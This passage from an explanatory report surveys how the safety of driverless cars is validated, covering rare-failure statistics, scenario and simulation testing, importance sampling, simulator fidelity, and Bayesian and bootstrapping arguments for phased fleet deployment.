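A developer who re-estimates the chance of a new kind of failure after every test, and stops as soon as it looks low enough, will tend to stop on a lucky result. Li and colleagues therefore derived an upper limit on this chance that remains valid however often the developer checks it. They tested it on 5,001 recorded sessions of AI agents writing software, of which 1,033 were candidate failures. An AI judge described the failures, and clustering sorted them into 538 kinds, with fewer than two examples per kind on average. It took an average of about 3,045 sessions to show, at 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. A robotaxi company would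 need a far lower limit per trip, and so more testing. Li and colleagues also note that no number of tests fixed in advance can guarantee a useful limit, because if there are enough rare kinds of failure, the chance of finding a new one could stay close to 1.

### Diminishing returns from debugging

Software engineers had evidence of this pattern long before driverless cars. During the testing of a command and control system, engineers tried to fix each fault as it appeared. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the failures and used a statistical model to estimate how long the program would then run, on average, before failing again.

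| Failures so far | Total running time in testing | Estimated average time to next failure (same unit) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so engineers remove them first. Later faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves the program less.

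This is one program and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini report consistently seeing the same pattern in their work. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running time. One such fault would hardly matter in a single machine, but in a fleet of 4,000 cars running day and night it would cause an error about every 15 months. A large program may contain many such faults.

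These results come from conventional programs and fall between Koopman's two extremes. Debugging kept improving the system, but each improvement took more testing than the last.

### Whether a learned system must meet every case

Koopman's arithmetic assumes that each fix prevents only one kind of failure. But a system that learns from data can generalise, so training it on one unusual vehicle may help it handle others it has not encountered. Schmidt and colleagues criticise lists of example edge cases for ignoring this. Suppose each fix in the heavy-tailed example also prevents 999 related kinds of failure. The 100,000 kinds then behave like 100 groups, each appearing once per 100 million miles, and a billion miles of testing finds them all. The dispute is therefore largely about how many related kinds of failure each fix prevents.

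People in the industry say that autonomous systems can apply what they learn to many unfamiliar situations. Olson of May Mobility told Tech Brew that the reasoning software he proposes would need much less data than memorising situations, which would take hundreds of millions of miles. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, said that end-to-end models, in which one learned system turns sensor data into driving decisions, can handle scenes they have never seen. Neither man gave a measurement to support these expectations. Waymo's record provides some indirect support, since the company would have difficulty opening in a new city within months if its cars had to learn every local oddity separately. But remote assistants help the cars in unfamiliar situations, so that record is not due to the software alone.

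Other evidence suggests that fixes do not always work, even for the case they were meant for. A school district tried to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses, but Koopman cites March 2026 reporting that the attempt failed. He speculates that bad behaviour may be harder to correct in end-to-end models because nobody knows which training data will change it. The coding agents that Li and colleagues studied are also learned systems built to handle new tasks, yet their failures fell into 538 kinds. That number may partly reflect how finely the clustering divided the failures, so it does not show how many separate fixes the agents would need.

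Systems can also generalise wrongly. Koopman describes two scenes that both contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is leaning on it, the car should stop, let the person cross, and go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any reasonable training set contains all three, but a system that applies what it learned from fixed signs would drive into the construction zone.

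### Noticing an unfamiliar situation and getting help

Koopman drew a different conclusion from the heavy tail in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*. He argued that cars need to detect when they are facing a surprise so they can stay safe despite it. The car then needs a fallback for when it can't safely continue normal automated driving. In a driverless car, this usually means stopping somewhere safe or asking a remote assistant for help.

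A fallback can help with kinds of failure that nobody has listed. Suppose the car in the heavy-tailed example recognises 90% of its surprises in time and handles them safely. Dangerous surprises then fall by 90%, from one per million miles to one per 10 million, compared with a 1% reduction from fixing a thousand kinds of surprise.

Recognising edge cases is the hard part. A typical detector scores how closely each input resembles the training data, for example by its distance to the nearest training examples, and raises an alarm if the score is below a threshold. If the threshold is too high, the car stops or calls for help too often, and if it is too low, the car keeps driving into danger. Schmidt and colleagues use separate detectors for unfamiliar objects in part of an image and for changes that affect all of it, such as fog, and report strong results on standard benchmarks.

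A detector of this kind has a good chance of flagging a flooded road if its training data contain no floods. The worker's stop sign is harder to flag because everything in the scene is familiar. Pal and colleagues warn that a system that encounters few out-of-distribution inputs may still be unreliable in many rare situations within its normal operation. Schmidt and colleagues also leave out dangers that a single image does not show, such as a child hidden behind a parked car.

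Koopman regards remote assistants as essential to the safety of today's robotaxis, except within very narrow operating limits. His 2026 essay explains that the car must first detect when it needs help, although machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they have not learned. The assistant must then understand the scene, which may depend on something that happened before the call, such as whether a person lying in the road was struck or tripped. Working this out can take tens of seconds while traffic keeps moving, and company policy may not allow the assistant to move the car. Assistants also make mistakes, and if one misreports the colour of a traffic light when the car requests it, the car cannot be expected to correct the error before it enters the junction.

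Koopman's list of steps shows why having remote assistants is not in itself evidence of safety. He claims that every robotaxi incident in the news comes from a failure in one of these steps. That is probably an overstatement, since some collisions leave no time to call an assistant, and preventing them would take better driving software. ISO 21448 also covers remote assistance where it can lead to hazards, so a developer has to examine the assistants' errors as well as the car's.

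A service makes money only if each assistant can look after many cars, which works as long as the cars need help at different times. In a power cut or a hurricane, much of the fleet may need help at once, and a company staffed for an ordinary day will leave many cars waiting in the road.

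## How rare failures are searched for before operation

Developers can stage rare situations in a simulator or on a closed track rather than wait for them to arise on the road. They can repeat each situation thousands of times with small changes, both to find failures that engineers can fix and to estimate how often the car would fail in service.

A method that finds many failures may not show how often they would occur in operation. If a team stages 1,000 near-collisions and the car crashes in 50 of them, the engineers have 50 crashes to study, but the car's crash rate on the road is not 5%, because near-collisions make up a tiny share of real driving. To work out the rate, the team must also know how often each staged situation occurs on the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, call this information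 the operational profile, a probability distribution over the situations that a system will meet. Software engineers typically ignore the profile when they look for bugs, but need it when they decide whether a program is reliable enough to accept.

Finding more failures may not make an autonomous car much safer, because many faults rarely cause a failure. Zhao and colleagues warn that a search for difficult scenarios may uncover mainly these faults, whereas ordinary driving tends to reveal on its own the faults that cause failures more often.

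### From a description to a test case

In scenario-based testing, engineers describe a situation and make the description more specific until a simulator can run it. They usually distinguish four levels. A functional scenario is a sentence in plain language, such as "a car in the next lane cuts in ahead". An abstract scenario puts that sentence into a machine-readable form. A logical scenario names the variables and their ranges, such as a gap of 0 to 50 metres and a closing speed of 0 to 8 metres per second. A concrete scenario gives each variable a single value.

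Liu and colleagues built part of their behavioural safety assessment this way and published the results in October 2026. In their cut-in scenario, the other car moves across at a constant speed and does not react to the car under test, so each case is defined by the gap and the relative speed when the other car starts to move over. To see which combinations occur in real traffic, they extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public collection of driving recordings.

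Each case was graded by how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision. A car that brakes at once needs a deceleration of v²/(2d), where v is the closing speed and d is the gap. The last column of the table gives this deceleration for a closing speed of 5 metres per second.

| Grade | Braking needed (m/s²) | Gap at a closing speed of 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 0.27 | Over 46 m |
| Low risk | 0.27 to 1.96 | 6.4 to 46 m |
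| Medium risk | 1.96 to 4.41 | 2.8 to 6.4 m |
| High risk | 4.41 to 7.06 | 1.8 to 2.8 m |
| Infeasible | Over 7.06 | Under 1.8 m |

The boundaries between the grades come mostly from how human drivers braked in the recorded cut-ins. Roughly one driver in ten braked harder than 1.96 m/s², and one in a hundred harder than 4.41 m/s². The last boundary is roughly the hardest braking that tyres allow on a dry road. The researchers drew no cases from the trivial grade, which any car should pass, or from the infeasible grade, where a collision is unavoidable.

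Nobody can test every combination in the remaining three grades. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that a car which passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. A pass in a harder case covers fewer similar cases, so hard cases have to be closer together. They add cases until their formula gives 95% confidence that the car avoids a collision across the whole range. The cut-in needed 36 cases, and all 14 driving skills together needed 783. The number per skill ranged from 33 for a pedestrian stepping into the road away from a crossing to 99 for an oncoming car turning left across the road.

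The reliability of the 95% figure depends on the assumption about neighbouring cases. For the cut-in, the researchers assumed a probability of 1 that a passed case has no hidden failure around it.

### How an open-source driving system scored

The researchers tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulated city traffic at up to 30 mph, in daylight and dry weather. They ran each case three times because the software may behave differently each time. A single collision counted as failing a skill, and the system passed 6 of the 14 skills.

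Autoware collided in 79% of the cases involving a pedestrian away from a crossing, 71% of those involving an oncoming car drifting into its lane, and 56% of those involving a car turning left in front of it. Other failures were infrequent, such as collisions during its own left turn across traffic, which occurred in 2.6% of cases. The researchers had given the software the true position of every road user, so poor detection cannot explain any of these collisions.

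Autoware avoided a collision in every cut-in test but over-reacted in 81% of them. Liu and colleagues count this as a weakness because unexpectedly hard braking can cause a rear-end collision.

The researchers chose the test cases for their difficulty and did not intend the percentages as crash rates. The 79% figure describes a set of difficult pedestrian cases, not Autoware's chance of hitting the next pedestrian it meets. The 14 skills also leave gaps, because they correspond to crash types that made up only 63.3% of crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021.

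Each skill had dozens of test cases, regardless of how often the situation occurs on the road. Whether this finds more faults than random driving depends on where the faults are. Suppose testers divide driving into 100 logical scenarios and run 100 tests of each, 10,000 in all. Suppose also that the car has one fault, which causes a failure in 1% of the tests of one scenario.

If that scenario makes up one in 10,000 real situations, 10,000 random samples of traffic would include it about once and have a 1% chance of revealing the fault. The scenario tests would have a 63% chance. But if the scenario makes up a fifth of all driving, random sampling would include it 2,000 times and almost certainly reveal the fault, while the scenario tests would miss it 37% of the time. The fault would also cause 2,000 times as many failures on the road as it would in the rare scenario. Zhao and colleagues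 derive the rule that dividing tests equally among n scenarios helps when the faulty one makes up much less than 1/n of operation and hurts when it makes up much more.

### Importance sampling

Testers can stage dangerous situations and still estimate a real failure rate, provided they correct for having staged them. Let P(x) be the probability that situation x occurs in traffic, and f(x) the probability that the car crashes in it. The crash rate is the sum over all situations:

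rate = Σ P(x) f(x)

Drawing situations from P(x) produces almost no crashes. Importance sampling draws them from a different distribution, q(x), that contains more of the dangerous ones. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

rate = Σ q(x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

A crash in situation x is therefore counted as its weight, P(x)/q(x), instead of as 1. The average of these weighted results over all tests is an unbiased estimate of the real crash rate, as long as q(x) is above zero in every situation where the car might crash.

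Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 is hard, and the car crashes in a tenth of the hard ones and in none of the others. Its true rate is one crash per 100,000 cut-ins, so a tester who copied ordinary traffic would need about 5 million cut-ins to see 50 crashes. If the tester makes half the cut-ins hard, 1,000 are enough, because the 500 hard ones produce about 50 crashes. Each crash is then weighted by the share of hard cut-ins in traffic divided by their share in the test, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one crash per 100,000 cut-ins, with roughly the same margin of error as the test with 5 million.

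The figure of one in 10,000 came from the traffic model, not from the tests. If one in 2,000 cut-ins is actually hard, the true crash rate is five times the tester's estimate of one per 100,000. Running more tests narrows the margin of error but does not correct the estimate.

A tester can also be wrong about where the danger lies. Suppose the car also crashes in one in 10,000 of the supposedly easy cut-ins, perhaps because it misjudges trailers. The true rate is then 11 per 100,000. The 500 easy tests have about a 95% chance of missing the fault, which leaves the estimate at one-eleventh of the true rate. If the fault appears once, that crash has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to roughly 200 per 100,000, about 18 times the true rate.

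A tester who ran only hard cut-ins would never see the trailer fault. For this reason, *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, recommends a "defensive mixture", in which some tests always come from ordinary operation. The article describes a 2026 method with three stages. Testers first fit a statistical model to estimate roughly where safe behaviour turns into failure, and use it to choose new tests near that boundary. They then sample heavily from the region where failures seem likely. Finally, they weight the results and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate at a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. In simulations of a car's cruise control and of a drone holding its height, the method gave tighter limits than ordinary sampling. DNV stresses that the limit holds only if the simulator and the assumed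 operating conditions are realistic.

### The curse of rarity

Importance sampling is easy to apply to a cut-in with two variables. It is harder to apply to a drive across a city, which involves many decisions by many road users. The weight of the drive is the product of the ratios for every decision whose probability the tester has changed. If the tester doubles the probability of 20 manoeuvres in a row, a drive that contains all 20 has a weight of about one in a million. A crash that happens without them can have a much larger weight and dominate the average. Liu and Feng (2022), in a preprint on the "curse of rarity", cite a result that the variance of the estimate can grow exponentially with the number of variables. They say this is why most earlier importance-sampling tests of driverless cars covered only simple scenarios.

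An older alternative, importance splitting, divides the route to a rare event into stages. Suppose one simulated drive in 100 brings two cars within five metres of each other, one in 100 of those brings them within one metre, and one in 100 of those ends in a crash. Crashes then occur once in a million drives. Testers can estimate each of the three probabilities from a few thousand runs by copying the drives that reach each stage and continuing from there. The difficulty is choosing the stages, especially in complex traffic.

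Using machine learning to work out how simulated traffic should behave to expose failures is difficult, because dangerous moments are so rare that nearly all the training data contain no information about them. A neural network learns by estimating, from a batch of examples, which way to adjust its parameters. Liu and Feng (2024) show in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that, under some simplifying assumptions, if only a fraction ρ of the examples matter, the variance of this estimate is at least 1/ρ times larger when all the examples are used than when only the ones that matter are used. If one example in a million matters, the variance is at least a million times larger. The problem gets worse as cars get safer, because dangerous moments become rarer.

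Liu and Feng argue that it makes no essential difference whether the distribution of dangerous events has a heavy tail. This seems right for estimating a crash rate, which depends on the total probability of all dangerous events. But the tail does seem to matter for repairing the car, as Koopman's example of two fleets showed.

### Dense reinforcement learning and a simulated town

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues addressed the curse of rarity by removing the long stretches of data in which everyone behaves as expected and keeping the moments that demand action. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility for automated vehicles, gives the example of another driver running a red light. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and reward, to train the cars around the one under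 test. They reported that the resulting traffic made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulated traffic did. If the same factor held for deaths, the 275 million failure-free miles in the RAND report would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000. Those miles would be simulated, however, so they would be evidence about real roads only to the extent that the simulation is accurate.

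Later work has extended the approach. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) used dense reinforcement learning to adapt the test environment. In its 2026 assessment, Liu's group, which includes several of the same researchers, applied the 2023 adversarial traffic method to whole trips through a simulated copy of Mcity with six signalled junctions and three roundabouts.

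At each moment, the program takes every manoeuvre a nearby car might make and multiplies the probability that a human driver would make it by the probability that it would lead to a crash. It then adds up these products for each car. The car with the highest total becomes the challenger and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more often than a human driver would, while the rest drive normally. The program records the ratio of real to test probability for each altered decision and uses these ratios to weight the final result.

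The Autoware driving software drove about 3,500 simulated laps, each ending in a crash or a completed circuit. It had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers in Michigan, who have 3 per million miles. The comparison is imperfect because the simulation counts contacts at under 5 mph, many of which people would never report, while Autoware had the advantage of perfect detection of other road users. These differences are unlikely to account for a factor of 1,000.

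The same laps revealed faults that the testers had not been looking for. At one roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path around an entering car and then froze. This happened only when the two cars were in one relative position, so scenario tests of slightly different positions could easily have missed it. For software faults of this kind, it is therefore unsafe to assume that a car that passes one case will pass similar ones. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the testers reported it. In another case, the car stopped at a green light because its prediction software ignored the red light facing a crossing car. The testers found this independently, but Autoware's manual already listed it as a limitation.

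One weakness of the method is that it uses a model of a human driver to identify which manoeuvres endanger the car under test, so it concentrates on situations in which a person would probably crash. Failures specific to the software, like the trailer fault in the cut-in example, can still appear, but mostly about as often as in ordinary driving.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable way a car could fail, instead of estimating its overall probability of failure. At each step of a simulation, the search program introduces a disturbance, such as an error in the measured position of a pedestrian. The simulator outputs whether the car has crashed, how close it came, and how probable the disturbance was. The search program uses reinforcement learning and receives a higher reward for crashes and for probable disturbances, so over many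 runs it learns which plausible sequences of errors cause a crash. Without the reward for probability, it could select implausible errors that would make almost any car crash, such as all the sensors being wrong by 20 metres.

A search for likely failures requires a model of how probable each disturbance is, which many simulators do not provide. Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, learned one from repeated simulations. They modelled errors in the positions and speeds that the perception software reports, which leaves far fewer possibilities to search than altering every pixel of a camera image. To find crashes in fewer runs, they also guided the search with the speed at which the car was closing on another road user.

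A system's total probability of failure can be much higher than the probability of its most likely failure. If a car can crash in a million different ways, each with a probability of one in a billion per run, it will crash about once in 1,000 runs. A search that returned only the most likely failure would give a figure a million times lower.

Such a search can also keep finding the same failure. According to Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, reinforcement-learning methods tend to exploit known failures and explore other situations poorly, so a list of 1,000 crashes may contain only versions of one fault. Their method tracks how well the program has explored each situation and does the early searching in less detailed simulators that need less computation. They demonstrated it only on a grid in which one agent tries to intercept another, which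 is much simpler than city traffic.

### Scenarios from language models

All these searches vary only quantities already in the simulator, so a search over the gap between vehicles and their closing speed cannot find a failure involving a kangaroo. Language models may help with this limitation because their training data includes descriptions of many unusual events.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop. One language model reads the requirements and a description of the robot and its surroundings, then writes a scenario as structured text. A second model critiques the scenario's realism so that the first can revise it. A simulator runs the scenario and returns scores, such as how close the robot came to an obstacle. The system then either varies a scenario that caused trouble or writes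 a new one. Afterwards, it groups the results to show which conditions trigger which weaknesses.

The researchers report that their system produced more edge cases and hazards than baseline methods. They argue that reinforcement learning, by contrast, lacks general knowledge of the world and needs millions of rounds of training. Their scenarios involve robots navigating around obstacles, so the result may not carry over to city traffic.

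A language model can generate a test scenario that includes a kangaroo, but this does not give the probability P(x) of encountering that scenario x in operation. Without P(x), the failures found cannot be weighted, so they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. The number of edge cases found per hour therefore measures only progress in finding failures. Using this metric may also reward a generator for producing many similar scenarios, or failures that would almost never occur.

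### When to stop testing

One possible criterion for ending a search for failures is coverage, the share of possible situations that the tests have included. But continuous variables have no natural divisions, so coverage depends on how engineers divide them. If they divide the gap and the closing speed of a cut-in into 10 bands each, 100 well-placed tests cover all 100 combinations. With 20 bands each, the same tests cover only a quarter of the 400 combinations. Ten variables with 10 bands each produce 10 billion combinations, too many to test.

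Zhao and colleagues point out that even 100% coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown, because coverage measures which situations the testers have tried, not how often the car will fail. They propose that testers instead estimate the failure rate within each logical scenario, multiply it by that scenario's share of real driving, and add up the results. Testers could stop once the total was acceptably low. The rule is principled, but it needs reliable shares for every scenario, and those change as cities add roads and roadworks. Zhao and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

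ISO 21448 contains a numerical stopping rule that applies the failure-free formula to hazardous behaviour. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the rule is valid only if the test routes sufficiently cover the relevant hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. The problem of coverage therefore remains, particularly for the unknown scenarios.

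### How well a simulator represents the road

Testing a driving system with the true positions of other road users saves a great deal of computing, but it leaves out perception errors, one of the main sources of failure. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a test can miss. In one real case, an insect landed on a car's rear camera, and the software that assembles a view of the surroundings showed a giant fly blocking the way. The researchers inserted six kinds of perception error into the data a simulated car used to make driving decisions. They ran 18,356 simulations of a junction without traffic lights, 9,661 of them with errors.

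In an experiment with one autonomous car at one junction, missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and errors in direction all significantly increased the odds of a collision. A gradual error in distance along a straight line brought cars closer together but did not significantly increase collisions. The experiment does not give a crash rate, because the researchers chose the errors without measuring how often real perception systems make them.

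The behaviour of simulated people is equally hard to get right. In the Mcity simulation, crashes happen because drivers sometimes overlook a nearby vehicle for a while. The researchers adjusted how often this happens until the simulated crashes resembled real ones. The simulation then produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Because they tuned the model to crash statistics, this match is weak evidence that it would be right about anything else, including how people behave around a driverless car.

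Learned simulators, or world models, may narrow both gaps. These neural networks are trained on recordings to generate realistic traffic or camera images. Liu and colleagues see potential in them but did not use generated images or a world model in this assessment. The curse of rarity also applies to learned simulators, because recordings of ordinary driving contain very few crashes.

Track tests avoid some of these problems but cover far fewer cases. At Mcity, Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 against a robotic platform carrying either a dummy car or a dummy child, and the Tesla passed all ten cases. They meant this only to show that the procedure works, and a car that failed a quarter of such cases would still pass ten in a row about one time in 18. To test heavier traffic, they drove a real car running Autoware on the empty track and fed its software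 the positions of virtual vehicles. It crashed into those vehicles much as it had in simulation. This test checks the car's physical responses, but the virtual drivers came from the same traffic model.

Zhao and colleagues suggest testing whether a simulator gives the same failure rate as the road. In their invented example, 500 road scenarios produce 17 near misses, a rate of 3.4%, while 2,000 simulated ones produce 45, or 2.25%. The tester wants 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points. The data support only 83% confidence, so the simulator fails. After engineers improve it, 2,000 runs produce 58 near misses, or 2.9%, which is just close enough to the road rate for the simulator to pass.

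A tolerance of two percentage points is far too wide for crashes, which may occur once in hundreds of thousands of miles. Five hundred road scenarios would probably contain no crash, and a simulator in which cars never crash would match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and conclude that, to trust a simulator, testers also need evidence about its physical models and the quality of its development, and that they should repeat the comparison as they collect more real driving data after deployment.

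## How earlier evidence can justify limited exposure

Road tests before release are too short to show a low death rate, and simulations are only as reliable as their models of the road. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, describe the resulting problem as circular. Only large-scale deployment can settle how safe a driverless car is, but a company needs confidence in the car's safety to justify deploying it. One way out is to start with so little exposure that modest confidence is enough, and to let each safe period justify a longer one. Whether this works depends on how strong the pre-release evidence is.

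### Positive trust balance

Traditional safety engineering assumes that the first unit sold is safe enough for mass production. Koopman and Wagner doubt that developers can show this for cars that rely on machine learning. They imagine a developer that simulates 10 billion miles, using 100 million miles of recorded driving as input and 10 million miles of road tests as a check. An event that happens once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings. If there are many different kinds of such rare events (a heavy tail), the car will regularly meet ones that the developer missed. The developer may reasonably expect the car to be safer than human drivers, but the true failure rate could still be much worse.

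Koopman and Wagner would accept a car based on that expectation if the developer commits to reducing the uncertainty once the car is in service. Their approach, which they call positive trust balance, has four parts: as much validation as is practicable, rigorous engineering, feedback from operation, and a safety culture. They set no numerical threshold, so much depends on whether someone outside the company can check each part.

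Validation is the easiest to check if the company shares its logs. An outsider can count miles and collisions and look for weaknesses the paper lists, such as driving only easy miles or changing the software halfway through a test campaign. Judging whether a simulator is realistic takes far more access and work.

An auditor can also use engineering records to check whether the conventional software follows the functional-safety standard ISO 26262, or whether someone trained a neural network on the data reserved for testing it. But evidence of good practice does not give a failure rate, and good practice for machine learning is still evolving.

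At the time of the decision, the company can only promise to act on feedback. It promises to track safety performance indicators, which are measurements from operation tied to the claims in its safety case, and to correct the causes of near misses without waiting for deaths. Outsiders can later check whether it did so only if it reports near misses as well as crashes.

Safety culture is the hardest part for outsiders to check and the part that commercial pressure is most likely to weaken. The paper warns against developers who lower their initial goals because they expect later updates to fix the bugs, and against those who use the immaturity of machine learning as an excuse to neglect established practice elsewhere. Developers make these choices mostly in internal meetings, so outsiders see little of them. Koopman (2023), in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told a US House committee that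 companies have significant incentives to cut corners on safety.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much road testing a given amount of earlier confidence can replace. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. Evidence rarely supports that much detail, and when a fleet has had no failures, the details assumed without evidence can determine the result.

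Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor, who states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below a target ε. Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence after the test.

Suppose the assessor wants to claim that the failure rate is no higher than p, which is less strict than ε, and the fleet has driven n miles without a failure. The worst prior then allows only two failure rates. It puts the probability θ on ε itself, the highest rate that a car meeting the target can have. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, because a car that only barely breaks the claim is the unacceptable car most likely to survive the test. The assessor's confidence in the claim is then:

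confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In the paper's main example, p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, ε is a hundredth of that, and θ is 90%. If 1,000 car designs fit the worst prior, 900 would be at the target and 100 would be just worse than human drivers. Over 69 million miles, about 99% of the good designs and 47% of the bad ones would have no deaths. That leaves 893 good designs and 47 bad ones, so a design with no deaths has a 95% probability of being good. The RAND report's calculation required 275 million miles for the same claim at 95% confidence.

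Of the two percentages, only the Bayesian one is the probability that the claim is true, and it depends on the assessor's starting belief. With a θ of only 10%, Zhao and colleagues require 476 million miles, far more than the RAND report does. Solving the formula for n at 95% confidence gives the other values in the table.

| Confidence θ before road testing | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
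|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |
| 95% | None |

The target ε affects the required distance much less than θ does. If the assessor is 90% confident that the car is ten times safer than human drivers, rather than a hundred times safer, the distance rises only from 69 million to 76 million miles. Even a target of half the human death rate requires only 137 million. A developer therefore gains little from an extreme target, and a modest one is easier to defend. The method never supports a claim stricter than ε, no matter how long the clean record is.

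A death drastically changes the calculation. Suppose one person has died and the company wants to claim a rate of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the human rate. A flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, requires 1.15 billion miles. The conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even with a θ of 90%. The assessor's belief that the rate is at or below ε allows for a nearly perfect car, which would almost never cause a death. In the worst case, the death is therefore strong evidence that the car's rate is above ε.

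The worst prior also depends on the claim, so using the worst prior for one claim to assess another can give a result that is too optimistic. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) add that the result is conservative only for the chosen statistical model. They cite work in which small departures from independence between failures changed the result significantly.

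### Confidence bootstrapping

Even 69 million miles is too far for a new company to drive before its first release. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) therefore replace the claim about a failure rate with the smaller claim that the fleet will get through a limited period without a mishap. A mishap can be a death, any accident or a dangerous near miss, depending on what the assessor wants to prevent. Once the fleet has completed one period safely, its record justifies a longer one.

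In the simplest version, the assessor starts with a confidence P that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. The assessor then considers the worst fault the system might have, which is one rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but frequent enough to appear in the next period. If P is 67%, an assessor who wants 90% confidence that the next period will be free of mishaps can allow as much operation as the fleet has already completed. The limit rises to three times that amount if P is 80%, and to ten times if P is 86%.

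It may be plausible that a mine truck with a simple, well-verified safety monitor has no dangerous faults, but this is not plausible for a robotaxi. For road vehicles, Bishop and colleagues instead use a belief that the mishap rate is very low, which gives nearly the same results as long as total exposure is small.

In the paper's example, a decision maker is 80% confident that a car has no more than one accident per 100 million km, and wants 90% confidence in each period. One test car drives for a month, covering 10,000 km. Its safe record justifies using three cars in the second month, and the safe record of those three justifies using nine in the third. After the third month, the cars have completed 13 vehicle-months, which is enough to justify 39 more, or 4.3 months for a fleet of nine.

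### How much risk the steps accept

Each step in this example allows up to a 10% chance of a mishap, but the total chance over any length of operation is at most 1 − P, or 20%, because a car without the fault never causes a mishap. Accidents in cars that meet the bound of one per 100 million km add less than one percentage point over the first 100 vehicle-months.

The first month is an exception to the 10% limit. Because the car has no record yet, the method can guarantee only the original 80% confidence, which is below the 90% that the decision maker wanted. Something other than bootstrapping must justify that month.

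Suppose there is a 20% chance that the car has a fault that causes an average of one mishap per ten vehicle-months, and an 80% chance that it has no fault.

| Stage | Vehicle-months | Chance that the first mishap occurs in this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1, one car | 1 | 1.9% |
| Month 2, three cars | 3 | 4.7% |
| Month 3, nine cars | 9 | 8.0% |
| Next 4.3 months, nine cars | 39 | 5.3% |

The chances add up to 19.9%, nearly the whole 20%. Deploying the fleet in steps limits how many cars are on the road when a faulty car causes a mishap, but it does not stop a mishap from eventually happening. A company that started with 1,000 of these faulty cars could expect about 100 mishaps in the first month unless it stopped the fleet sooner.

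Koopman argues against this kind of reasoning in his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022). He says that relying on a record of mishap-free testing, phased deployment, or arguments that the software is "probably perfect" exposes road users to undue risk. In his slides *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he calls driver-out "safety testing" unsafe.

The numbers support part of his objection. The 13 vehicle-months in the example come to about 81,000 miles, and a car with a hundred times the death rate of human drivers would have a better than 90% chance of completing them without a death. The clean record is therefore almost no evidence about deaths, and confidence in the car must come almost entirely from earlier evidence. But the short distance also limits the harm, since even such a car would kill fewer than 0.1 people on average over those miles.

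Koopman would instead base expansion on how well the whole safety case holds up, not on the number of miles driven without incident. This need not conflict with the method of Bishop and colleagues, which also requires evidence from outside road testing. But a company would misuse that method if it treated each month without incident as independent proof that the car was ready for a larger fleet.

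Fleet growth also shortens the period that a clean record covers. With P at 92% and a required confidence of 95%, a year of safe operation justifies another five years if the fleet stays the same size. If the company adds cars at a steady rate, the same record covers only about another 17 months, because more cars use up the permitted exposure faster. In one example, quadrupling production in the fifth year cuts the remaining period from 7.2 years to 4.5. A company can avoid a sharp drop by increasing production in smaller steps.

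One mishap ends the calculation, because it disproves the belief that the system has no fault. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on. A car that meets the bound of one accident per 100 million km has only a 0.1% chance of an accident in its first 100,000 km, so an early accident is a serious warning. But a large fleet will eventually have accidents even if its cars meet the bound, and the method then cannot determine whether the accidents happened by chance or because the cars are less safe than the bound requires.

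### What a software update does to old miles

Miles driven by an old version of the software are evidence about a new version only if the safety of the two is related. Zhao and colleagues represent this relationship with a second confidence, φ, that the new version's death rate is no higher than the old version's.

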